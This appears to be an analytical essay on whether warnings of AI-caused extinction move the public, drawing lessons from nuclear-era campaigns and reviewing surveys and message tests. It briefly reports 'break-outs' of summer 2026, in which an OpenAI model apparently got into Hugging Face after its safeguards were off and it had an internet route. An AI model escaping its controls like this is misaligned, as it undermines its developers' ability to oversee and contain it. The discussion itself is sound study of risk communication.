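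By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted a temporary halt to nuclear tests to continue. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. Mian and colleagues, who campaign on nuclear weapons, give some credit to the thousands of scientists who supported the campaign against testing. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also terrified the American and Soviet governments, so it is hard to say how much the campaign added.

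Then most people stopped thinking about nuclear war. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by 1965. The Student Peace Union's earlier conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and the group disbanded. Concern fell even though the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it.

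Boyer gives five reasons for the change:

- The danger seemed smaller. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and relations with the Soviet Union improved.
- The danger became harder to picture. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television, and memories of Hiroshima faded.
- Officials promised great benefits from peaceful nuclear energy. In 1967 President Johnson gave a speech calling nuclear power the "key to a golden age of mankind".
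- Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, and their theory of deterrence reassured people that the weapons would prevent their own use.
- The Vietnam War took over. In a 1969 poll 63% of people named Vietnam among the country's most important problems, and 2% named nuclear war. The new student radicals also had little respect for the older campaigners.

Boyer also considers two explanations that might occur to people who worry about AI. He thinks both are partly right, but points out that neither can explain why concern rose and fell. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed that people facing nuclear annihilation go numb because they cannot bear to think about it. But the weapons could have numbed people just as well in 1961, when Americans were asking the government for advice on fallout shelters. Others blamed the Pentagon and the companies that built the weapons, but the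 contractors were there throughout, whether concern was high or low.

This is some evidence against the idea that fear of extinction paralyses people. Americans thought about nuclear war a great deal when it seemed likely, and stopped when it seemed less likely or something else seemed more urgent. But all five changes on Boyer's list happened within a few years of each other, so nobody can measure how much each one mattered.

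Meyer sees the same pattern in later campaigns. Movements grow around demands simple enough to fit on a placard, and they shrink once governments seem able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it. A partial success can therefore end pressure for anything more. The arms-control specialist Bernard Feld called the 1963 treaty "an arms-control disaster", although it may have been good for the environment. Campaigners who won a law requiring AI companies to report break-outs could likewise lose support for further measures if the public then assumed that somebody was dealing with AI.

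### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about families in Kansas and Missouri before, during and after a nuclear war. By the end most of the main characters are dead or dying of radiation sickness. A closing caption said that a real war would probably be worse and expressed the hope that the film would inspire people and their leaders to find a way to prevent one, but it did not suggest how.

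About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, according to most accounts. Supporters of a nuclear freeze, who wanted both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, expected the film to bring them many recruits, while conservatives expected hysteria. Psychiatrists issued warnings, and several groups set up telephone lines for distressed viewers. Overpeck found that these lines received few calls. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, most of them in favour of the film, which is very few for an audience of that size.

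Researchers had time to prepare, so the film is unusually well studied. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, conducted random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views of defence or nuclear war, nor did it start a new antinuclear crusade. The one surprising change was that people rallied behind President Reagan, whose military policies the film's director had meant to attack.

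The rally is less surprising given what followed the film. ABC interviewed the Secretary of State, George Shultz, immediately afterward, and he said that preventing nuclear war was the purpose of Reagan's policies. The White House had prepared for weeks, sending arguments to officials and friendly columnists, according to the master's thesis *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023). The film had frightened people without naming a remedy, and the government offered its own policies as one.

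The freeze also had little room to gain support. In some polls, as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured it by 1982, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would comply. Watching a nuclear attack on Kansas City in The Day After would not have settled that doubt.

The telephone surveys took place on the night of the film, when little else could have changed people's minds, so the film and the discussion after it probably caused any difference. But people may need days of conversation before they change their views or join a group, and a survey that night would miss this.

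Two other studies followed people for longer. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), interviewed the same people before and after the film. It affected how much they thought and knew about nuclear war more than it affected their attitudes. Schofield and Pavelchak, in *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. They argued that the polls had missed most of the film's impact because the questions were mainly about government policy.

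In their survey, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war after the broadcast than before it. They also thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to. Critics of frightening messages would predict these more passive feelings. Yet the same people, especially those who had watched the film, were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear weapons.

That combination doesn't fit Witte's model well. Perhaps some people wanted to act even though they doubted it would help, or they may have told interviewers they intended to act because saying so was easy. The records of calls and other contacts that Crossen and colleagues examined are a better guide to behaviour, and they showed no large increase in activism.

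Schofield and Pavelchak also found many of the changes among people who had not watched the film, and concluded that the publicity around it had contributed to its impact. This is plausible, since the argument about the film had filled newspapers for weeks. But other news could have had the same effect. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, which gave people good reason to feel more helpless about nuclear war whether or not they had seen the film.

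The shock seems to have worn off quickly. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) measured the mood of 37 viewers immediately before and after they watched *The Day After*. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80, and depression and hostility rose too. Three days later, the 19 people who returned the final questionnaire were about as anxious as before the film. The sample was small, many of the volunteers came from a church or a medical school, and the people who never replied may have been the most upset. For comparison, men who watched a film about woodworking-shop accidents in an earlier experiment had become slightly more anxious than the men who watched *The Day After*.

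National polls also suggest a modest effect. According to Powell, the share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51% in June 1983, 59% in late September and 60% in December. Most of the rise therefore came before the film, and probably had more to do with the Soviet Union shooting down a Korean airliner on 1 September. In a December poll, 18% named nuclear war as the country's top problem, about twice the average for the year, but 52% named the economy.

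The effect of a warning may depend on the kind of fear it produces. Powell describes a study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman of surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics than their classmates. Those who thought annihilation was likely, and that humanity probably would not survive, were less interested in politics and more inclined to feel worthless. Students who worried often were no more likely than others to despair. These are only correlations, and unhappy teenagers may be more pessimistic about everything. But they suggest that campaigners could get people to think about extinction from AI more often without convincing them that it is coming.

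### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

*The Day After* barely moved the public, but it could still have mattered by influencing President Reagan. He watched it at Camp David before the broadcast and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Powell says the film began a political conversion in Reagan, and repeats a story that Reagan sent the director a telegram crediting the film with a part in the treaty, but the director said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth.

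Reagan called the film depressing and resolved "to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, but he didn't describe the film as changing his mind. Overpeck notes that Reagan went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe, and finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. Reagan had said in April 1982, long before he saw the film, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

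Several other things happened between the film and the treaty. In November 1983 the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for preparations for an attack, and Reagan later learned how frightened Soviet leaders had been. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted an agreement. The film may have strengthened feelings Reagan already had, but the evidence that it changed American policy is weak.

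Meyer warns against relying on leaders' recollections at all, because leaders prefer to take credit for their decisions and seldom admit that protesters influenced them. He would rather look for policy changes that are hard to explain without public pressure. On that basis he credits the freeze movement with helping to push Reagan back to arms control, which gave Gorbachev room for reform. The case for the movement is stronger than the one for the film, because the movement had members, allies in Congress and a specific demand, and kept up the pressure for years. Meyer's conclusion is still an inference, and the movement did not get the freeze it campaigned for.

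### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, cooling land across much of the Northern Hemisphere to about −25°C and perhaps killing everyone. He and four colleagues had done the calculations, and he announced the result on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the country. A conference followed the next day, with a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. The team had hired a public relations firm to promote the announcement and the conference.

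The full paper did not appear in *Science* until December. Critics objected that Sagan had gone to the public before other researchers could check the work. The objection is partly fair. The team had shown its results to other scientists at a private meeting in April, but newspaper readers learned the most frightening conclusion two months before most climate scientists could read the calculations behind it.

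Other researchers then found milder effects. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a nuclear war would cause something more like a "nuclear fall". Harvests might still fail disastrously, but humanity would probably survive. By then, Powell writes, the original idea had caught on with the public, and the correction did little to change that.

Later research has supported the warning of famine more than the warning of extinction. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could damage harvests across South Asia. It did not, and this smaller prediction hurt his reputation more than his warnings about nuclear war did.

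There is little evidence that the warnings affected the public, whose worry about nuclear war barely rose between September and December 1983. The *Parade* article told readers, in a box headed "Something you can do", to write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Writing was easy, but the article gave readers little reason to believe that their letters would make a difference.

Sagan may have had more influence on leaders. Congress held a hearing on nuclear winter in 1985, and Gorbachev said in 2000 that the research had encouraged him to act. Leaders' memories are weak evidence here too, although Gorbachev's is somewhat stronger because he was crediting someone else.

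The case supports publishing evidence along with warnings. Thompson and Schneider could correct Sagan because his team had published a model whose assumptions about smoke and climate they could test with a better one. A researcher who bases a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI on personal judgement gives other scientists much less to test.

### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

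People who warn of extinction from AI cannot cite a disaster like Hiroshima, as the atomic scientists could. But Hiroshima was of limited help to the scientists, because most Americans knew what the bomb had done, approved of its use, and did not want to give up control of it. A disaster caused by AI might likewise persuade people that the technology is powerful without persuading them to accept international limits.

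Nuclear weapons were also easier to see than the dangers of AI. In the 1950s there were mushroom clouds on television and air-raid drills in schools, and in 1961 the government began preparing a civil defence booklet, of which it distributed 35 million copies. After 1963 the weapons were mostly out of sight, and concern faded even as the arsenals grew. AI is more like nuclear weapons after 1963. People use it every day, but getting help with homework reminds them of its benefits, much as nuclear power stations reminded people of the benefits of nuclear technology in the 1960s. Concern about extinction may therefore depend on frightening events, such as the break-outs of summer 2026, and fade between them.

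Money is probably the most important difference. Contractors made large profits from building nuclear weapons, and whole regions depended on the work, but hardly anyone hoped to gain from using the weapons. AI companies earn money when people use their products, and many users would be sorry to lose them. The campaign against nuclear testing didn't ask ordinary Americans to give up anything they used, and it promised to keep radioactive strontium out of their children's milk. A campaign to halt superintelligence asks people to give up benefits they have been told to expect.

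## Whether talk of extinction raises concern and crowds out present harms

The distraction claim is that a warning of extinction, even if people believe it, could do harm by drawing their attention away from the damage AI already does. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* advised people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who works on present harms, sees the talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies.

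### How talk of extinction might distract people

Most critics who claimed in 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms did not explain how. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did, in a Noema magazine essay that year called *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They note that governments pass only so many laws a year and funders have only so much money. Attention is limited too, and people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a dramatic subject can draw in everybody at once. They argue that if extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers will get less attention, and so will problems outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war.

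They also worry about poorly targeted rules. Limiting the open release of AI models might make sense to someone who fears a superintelligence spreading across the internet, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to examine the models and help a few companies dominate the market.

Richards and colleagues accept that AI could conceivably cause extinction, want some research on the risk to continue, and grant that the subject gets policymakers interested in AI safety. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but which governments spend little on because it is so unlikely.

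Their most contentious point is that attention to extinction may weaken work on present harms, but "the converse is not true". They reason that an AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could kill everyone, such as gaining control of weapons, or of mines, power stations and chip factories that ran without people. Researchers and governments working on nearer problems would therefore have time to notice and step in, even though an hour spent on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction.

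That is reasonable if the checkpoints are visible and somebody is watching them, but it will not reassure anyone who expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions. The asymmetry therefore depends on extinction being unlikely, which is what the two sides disagree about. Even if warnings were proven to take attention from present harms, whether they were still worthwhile would depend on how likely extinction is. If the chance within a decade is 10%, the warnings would justify giving somewhat less attention to copyright, but if it is one in a million, almost any loss of attention would be too much.

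Coxon's post in September 2026 revived the argument. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but thinks the law should deal with fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who says claims about existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen, intentionally or not. Ball adds that stories about AI "going rogue" take the blame off the companies.

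Gary Marcus also thinks talk of doom has made matters worse, mainly because investors put billions more into AI companies each time someone says that AI will kill us all. He argues that the net effect of a decade of such talk has been to make the leading companies richer and more powerful, and he considers that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself.

These critics are making several claims, which predict different things:

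- People who read about extinction should care less about present harms.
- Journalists, funders and legislators should neglect present harms as they turn to extinction.
- People who read about extinction should hold companies less responsible for what AI does.
- Investors should give AI companies more money because of the warnings.

Researchers have tested the first of these claims properly, and there is some evidence about the others.

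### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers based the headlines on real ones but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

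Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment asked all three questions.

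The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the many hypotheses tested in each experiment.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
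| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, though only one of those six is clearly different from zero. The estimates should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people from these risks. If anything, reading that AI might end humanity seems to have made people slightly more willing to believe that it could also spread misinformation or take jobs. This makes sense if people have a general impression of how dangerous AI is and any bad news about AI worsens it.

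The one negative result deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. Perhaps losing a job seems less serious after reading about extinction. But the third experiment, which was larger and had participants rate every immediate harm on the list rather than one chosen at random as before, found a small difference in the opposite direction. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.16, which would be a very small distraction even if it were real.

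Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. But AI already produces biased decisions, so even Hubinger would presumably rate bias as more likely than extinction. People scored the two kinds of risk about the same for impact. It is hard to believe they thought a biased hiring program would be as bad as the death of everyone. They may have had no room to express the difference on a scale that stops at ten, or they may not have imagined extinction literally.

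Gilardi told the university's news service that people are "much more worried about present risks" (University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*), a stronger claim than those ratings can support. Hoes said, more cautiously, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

### Ratings don't make people choose

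People filling in rating scales can give every problem a high score, but a minister with one bill to introduce this year or a foundation with one grant left has to choose between problems. Richards and colleagues were writing about choices like these, so the distraction they fear could happen even if nobody became less concerned about bias.

Researchers could test the distraction claim more closely by making people choose between extinction risk and present harms. They could show people the same headlines and then ask them to divide £100 between a charity that works on extinction and one that works on deepfakes, or to pick one subject for the next parliamentary hearing. The first two experiments included questions about the importance of other social issues and about a petition for responsible AI, but the article's conclusion about distraction is based only on capability, likelihood and impact.

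The experiments were also brief. People read five headlines in one sitting and answered straight away. They were paid volunteers from the survey website Prolific, balanced by gender and political ideology but not otherwise representative of either country. These limits aren't reasons to doubt the result, but months of front-page stories about extinction might have a different effect.

Hoes and Gilardi have still seriously weakened the simplest version of the distraction claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about anything else. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, responded to their article by publicly admitting he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because he had seen campaigners on safety and on present harms benefit from each other's work, even though they were generally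 unwilling to collaborate.

### Attention from governments and funders

In late 2023 a researcher in AI governance looked for signs that worry about extinction had displaced other concerns, and found few. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had complained that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in the second half of 2023.

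Funders kept supporting organisations that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms.

The pattern was similar in Google searches. Weeks with more searches about extinction from AI tended to have slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype. They had fewer searches about copyright, though interest in copyright rose over the whole period. The researcher could not distinguish the effect from zero for most of the subjects and people he checked.

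The AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in November 2023, is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they had chosen dangers that needed international agreement and that other meetings and national governments were better placed to handle the rest. That is a fair reason, but a summit's agenda is the kind of limited space that Richards and colleagues had in mind.

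This evidence against displacement is modest. ChatGPT had made every AI topic more popular, so money and attention for present harms could have grown and still been less than they would have been without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so they may have chosen some of the August 2023 grants before the Statement appeared. The researcher who collected the evidence worked closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, as he disclosed.

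*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. It contrasts this argument with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and concludes that how talk of extinction affects institutions, funding and regulators remains an open question.

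Coxon's post made extinction a leading news story almost overnight, so it offers an unusually good test of whether such talk crowds out present harms. Researchers could count newspaper articles and parliamentary questions about deepfakes, biased algorithms and AI fraud in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026. Newspapers have limited space, so if extinction displaces other subjects anywhere, it should do so there first. Most big stories reduce other coverage for a week, which would be no great loss, but a drop lasting six months would support the critics.

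Some people who fear extinction complain that attention to present harms crowds out their own concern. They say that arguments about bias and offensive chatbots gave "AI safety" a bad name among politicians who might otherwise have listened to their warnings. The evidence that talk of extinction doesn't crowd out present harms does not show that they are wrong.

### Whether warnings shift the blame or enrich the companies

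Ball's complaint about blame concerns one of the break-outs of summer 2026, in which an OpenAI model got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share data and models. Many news reports said the model had gone rogue. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were switched off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

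Both descriptions can be true. The model did something its makers did not want, and its makers had left it able to do so. But a reader who is told only about the model's behavior may conclude that nobody was at fault, so Ball is right that journalists should report the makers' part in it.

There is a little evidence on whether frightening articles affect readers this way. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports a study in which 97 Americans read the packet of articles labelled "Doomsday" in the first half of 2026. Before and after reading, they saw short accounts of harm involving AI, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the company and the AI by responsibility. The company's ranking hardly changed. The data were about three times as likely if the packet had no effect on that ranking as if it had one,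 which is fairly weak evidence against Ball's worry.

After reading the packet, the same people used slightly more human terms for AI when they described a conversation with a chatbot. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but it reports a ratio of only 2.7 to 1, which is weak by the usual standards. In any case, people can talk about a chatbot as if it were a person and still blame the company that made it.

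Marcus's claim about money is harder to test. Investment in AI has grown enormously while people have warned about extinction, but sales and capabilities have grown too, and investors would have noticed those without any warnings. Some of them plausibly hear "this could kill everyone" and remember only that the technology must be very powerful. American officials who respond to the nuclear comparison by calling for a new Manhattan Project seem to do much the same. But Marcus offers no way to tell how much of the money came because of the warnings, and a company whose own staff say it may kill everyone also invites regulation and lawsuits.

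He is more convincing when he says that the people who worry about extinction have themselves raised a lot of money, perhaps close to a billion dollars, without producing a proven solution to the central problem. Whether this took money from work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with it. A donor who mainly fears extinction might well have given to pandemic prevention instead.

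### Whether warnings make people more worried about extinction

Much of the argument about distraction assumes that warnings of extinction make people more worried about it. They do seem to, though the effects in experiments are modest. In Hoes and Gilardi's first and third experiments, five headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

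The "Doomsday" packet was longer and more frightening. It included a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". After reading it, people had a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that companies can test AI for safety. The result was inconclusive for the fear most closely connected with extinction, that humans will lose control of AI. The packet did not change readers' views about whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other workers, so it did not crowd out that concern or add to it.

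The reading may not have caused the fall in confidence about safety testing. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for every participant, and the second set may simply have drawn more pessimistic answers. The result on AI's effect on society is easier to trust because that question was the same both times.

An older experiment suggests that a general sense of menace also matters. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes a nationally representative survey in which some people read about AI as a source of social progress and others read about it as a Pandora's box. The first group supported AI more. It's unclear how much of the gap came from fear rather than hope, and a Pandora's box is a vaguer threat than extinction. Pictures made no difference, even those of menacing AIs from films, which is weak evidence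 against the common idea that *The Terminator* shapes what people think about AI.

Experts are harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI and randomly gave each one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including a sober account of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid story about the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a news article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction.

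Concern rose slightly after people read the texts, but too little for Field to establish that the texts had caused the increase. Responses were similar even though the texts were very different. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Still, Field found no sign that a short warning changes the minds of people who have already thought about AI for years.

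### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience just before and just after the Harvard talk in March 2026, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50% to 70%. Soares, who is president of MIRI and co-wrote the book under discussion, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

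The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the median answer moved up by one range. The average estimate rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 a higher one and 6 a lower one. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside interference, so someone who expected governments to step in could answer 70% and still have a much lower p(doom).

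People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| How much people had already heard about the subject | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One would expect this pattern if people were learning from the talk, since newcomers had the most to learn. But newcomers may also be the easiest to sway with a one-sided case, or the most eager to give the answer the speaker wanted. Without a control group, the study can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't show how much an equally good talk by Marcus or LeCun would have moved people. The drop among self-described experts comes from just two people.

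The audience was also unusual, since people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction and nearly all already agreed with the 2023 Statement. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, including the pressure people may have felt to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll.

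The study is best read as evidence that an hour of argument can noticeably change some interested people's views, at least immediately afterward. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't follow up with their participants either, so we don't know whether the concern these warnings produce lasts longer than the anxiety of people who watched *The Day After*, which had faded within three days.

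## Which messages and which messengers people believe

The volunteers in these experiments had to read whatever the researchers gave them, but campaigners have to choose a subject that will get people's attention and a speaker people will believe. Campaigners have tested both subjects and speakers, using techniques from market research and election campaigns.

### Eighteen messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* directly compared messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 short messages, three on each theme. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

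They used maximum difference scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst items from a small set. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Here is an invented question of that kind:

> Which of these messages do you find most compelling, and which least?
>
> A. AI could take your job before you have time to train for another.
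>
> B. Children are confiding in AI chatbots that nobody has checked for safety.
>
> C. AI could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction.
>
> D. AI could cause the extinction of the human race.

Suppose a woman sees messages A, B, C and D, and picks B as the most compelling and D as the least. Her two choices show that she prefers B to the other three, and A and C to D. This ranks five of the six possible pairs, leaving only A and C unranked. Over 15 questions, each person saw each message three or four times on average, so the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times.

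The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times they saw it. If people saw message B 3,500 times and picked it as most compelling 1,400 times and least compelling 600 times, its score would be about 0.23. This method makes people choose between messages, which the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not.

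Among the message themes, jobs ranked first, children second, weapons of mass destruction in the middle, and extinction last. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups of respondents, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. All three messages about children did well, and even people without children ranked that theme second. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

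Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a subject. One message on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score, which would have been about zero without it. Different messages about extinction might also have scored better, though perhaps not by much, because Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation.

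*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* supports the same conclusion. In its main experiment, 718 people received articles that described AI either in human terms ("how they think") or in plainer ones. This difference in style had little or no effect on their opinions, while the "Doomsday" packet, which differed in substance, changed some readers' views in a single sitting.

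Messages about AI helping someone use weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, even though such weapons could kill enormous numbers of people. So people do not seem to reject a danger simply because it is huge. They may find a weapon easier to believe in because they know what it does and can imagine who would use it. But these messages didn't compare the danger of AI to that of the weapons, so the test can't show how the nuclear comparison would have done.

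### What a ranking cannot show

Maximum difference scaling ranks messages against each other, so it would have given some of the 18 messages negative scores even if all of them had made people want to sign a petition.

A ranking also doesn't show whether a message changes anyone's mind. Suppose a message about AI taking jobs raises the share of people worried about this from 70% to 71%, while a message about extinction raises the share worried about extinction from 40% to 46%. Most people might well call the jobs message more compelling because they already agreed with it, but the extinction message would have changed six times as many minds. In reality, the jobs message could change more minds. To find out, researchers would have to give each person one message, chosen at random, and measure their concern afterwards.

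The "Doomsday" packet might also have ranked last in the message test, but it still changed some views. However, its readers were paid to finish it, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. The packet is therefore a better guide to how reading a message affects people's views, while the message test probably better predicts which messages they would stop to read.

People's reactions also depend on what they are asked to do. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and asked when AI companies should face major fines. Both work for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for states to remain free to regulate AI. Nationally, 70% of voters supported major fines if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% supported them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a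 power plant. Support was therefore about as high for a rogue AI as for a harmed child when the danger was specific and somebody could be punished for it. Shutting down a power plant is far less serious than killing everyone, but the result suggests that people can take loss of control seriously.

Finally, people may find a message compelling and do nothing about it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Warning about jobs, the theme that came first, may therefore be a poor way to get people to write to their representatives.

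The evidence for messages about harm to children is slightly better, because it measures what people did. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 Statement and the British summit on AI safety. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine and his family's lawsuit over the part they believed a chatbot had played. But a search takes only a few seconds, and the interest may have faded quickly.

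Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say that they want to mobilise the public. Their result suited the strategy they were recommending, which is a reason for somebody else to repeat the test. However, they are not hostile to the message that lost, since they believe that AI could cause human extinction. They hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce that danger. They admit that such a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots.

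The test ran about nine months before the break-outs of summer 2026, so its respondents had less reason than people do now to take loss of control seriously.

### A warning from an executive and a real event

Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, came across evidence of how much a real event can matter. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as they find it more or less convincing. Researchers can then see which sentences persuaded people or put them off, and ask why.

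The firm wanted a persuasive case for safety rules. The script began with harms people already recognised, such as lost jobs and damage to children, then moved to catastrophe and ended with six policy proposals. In the first round, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

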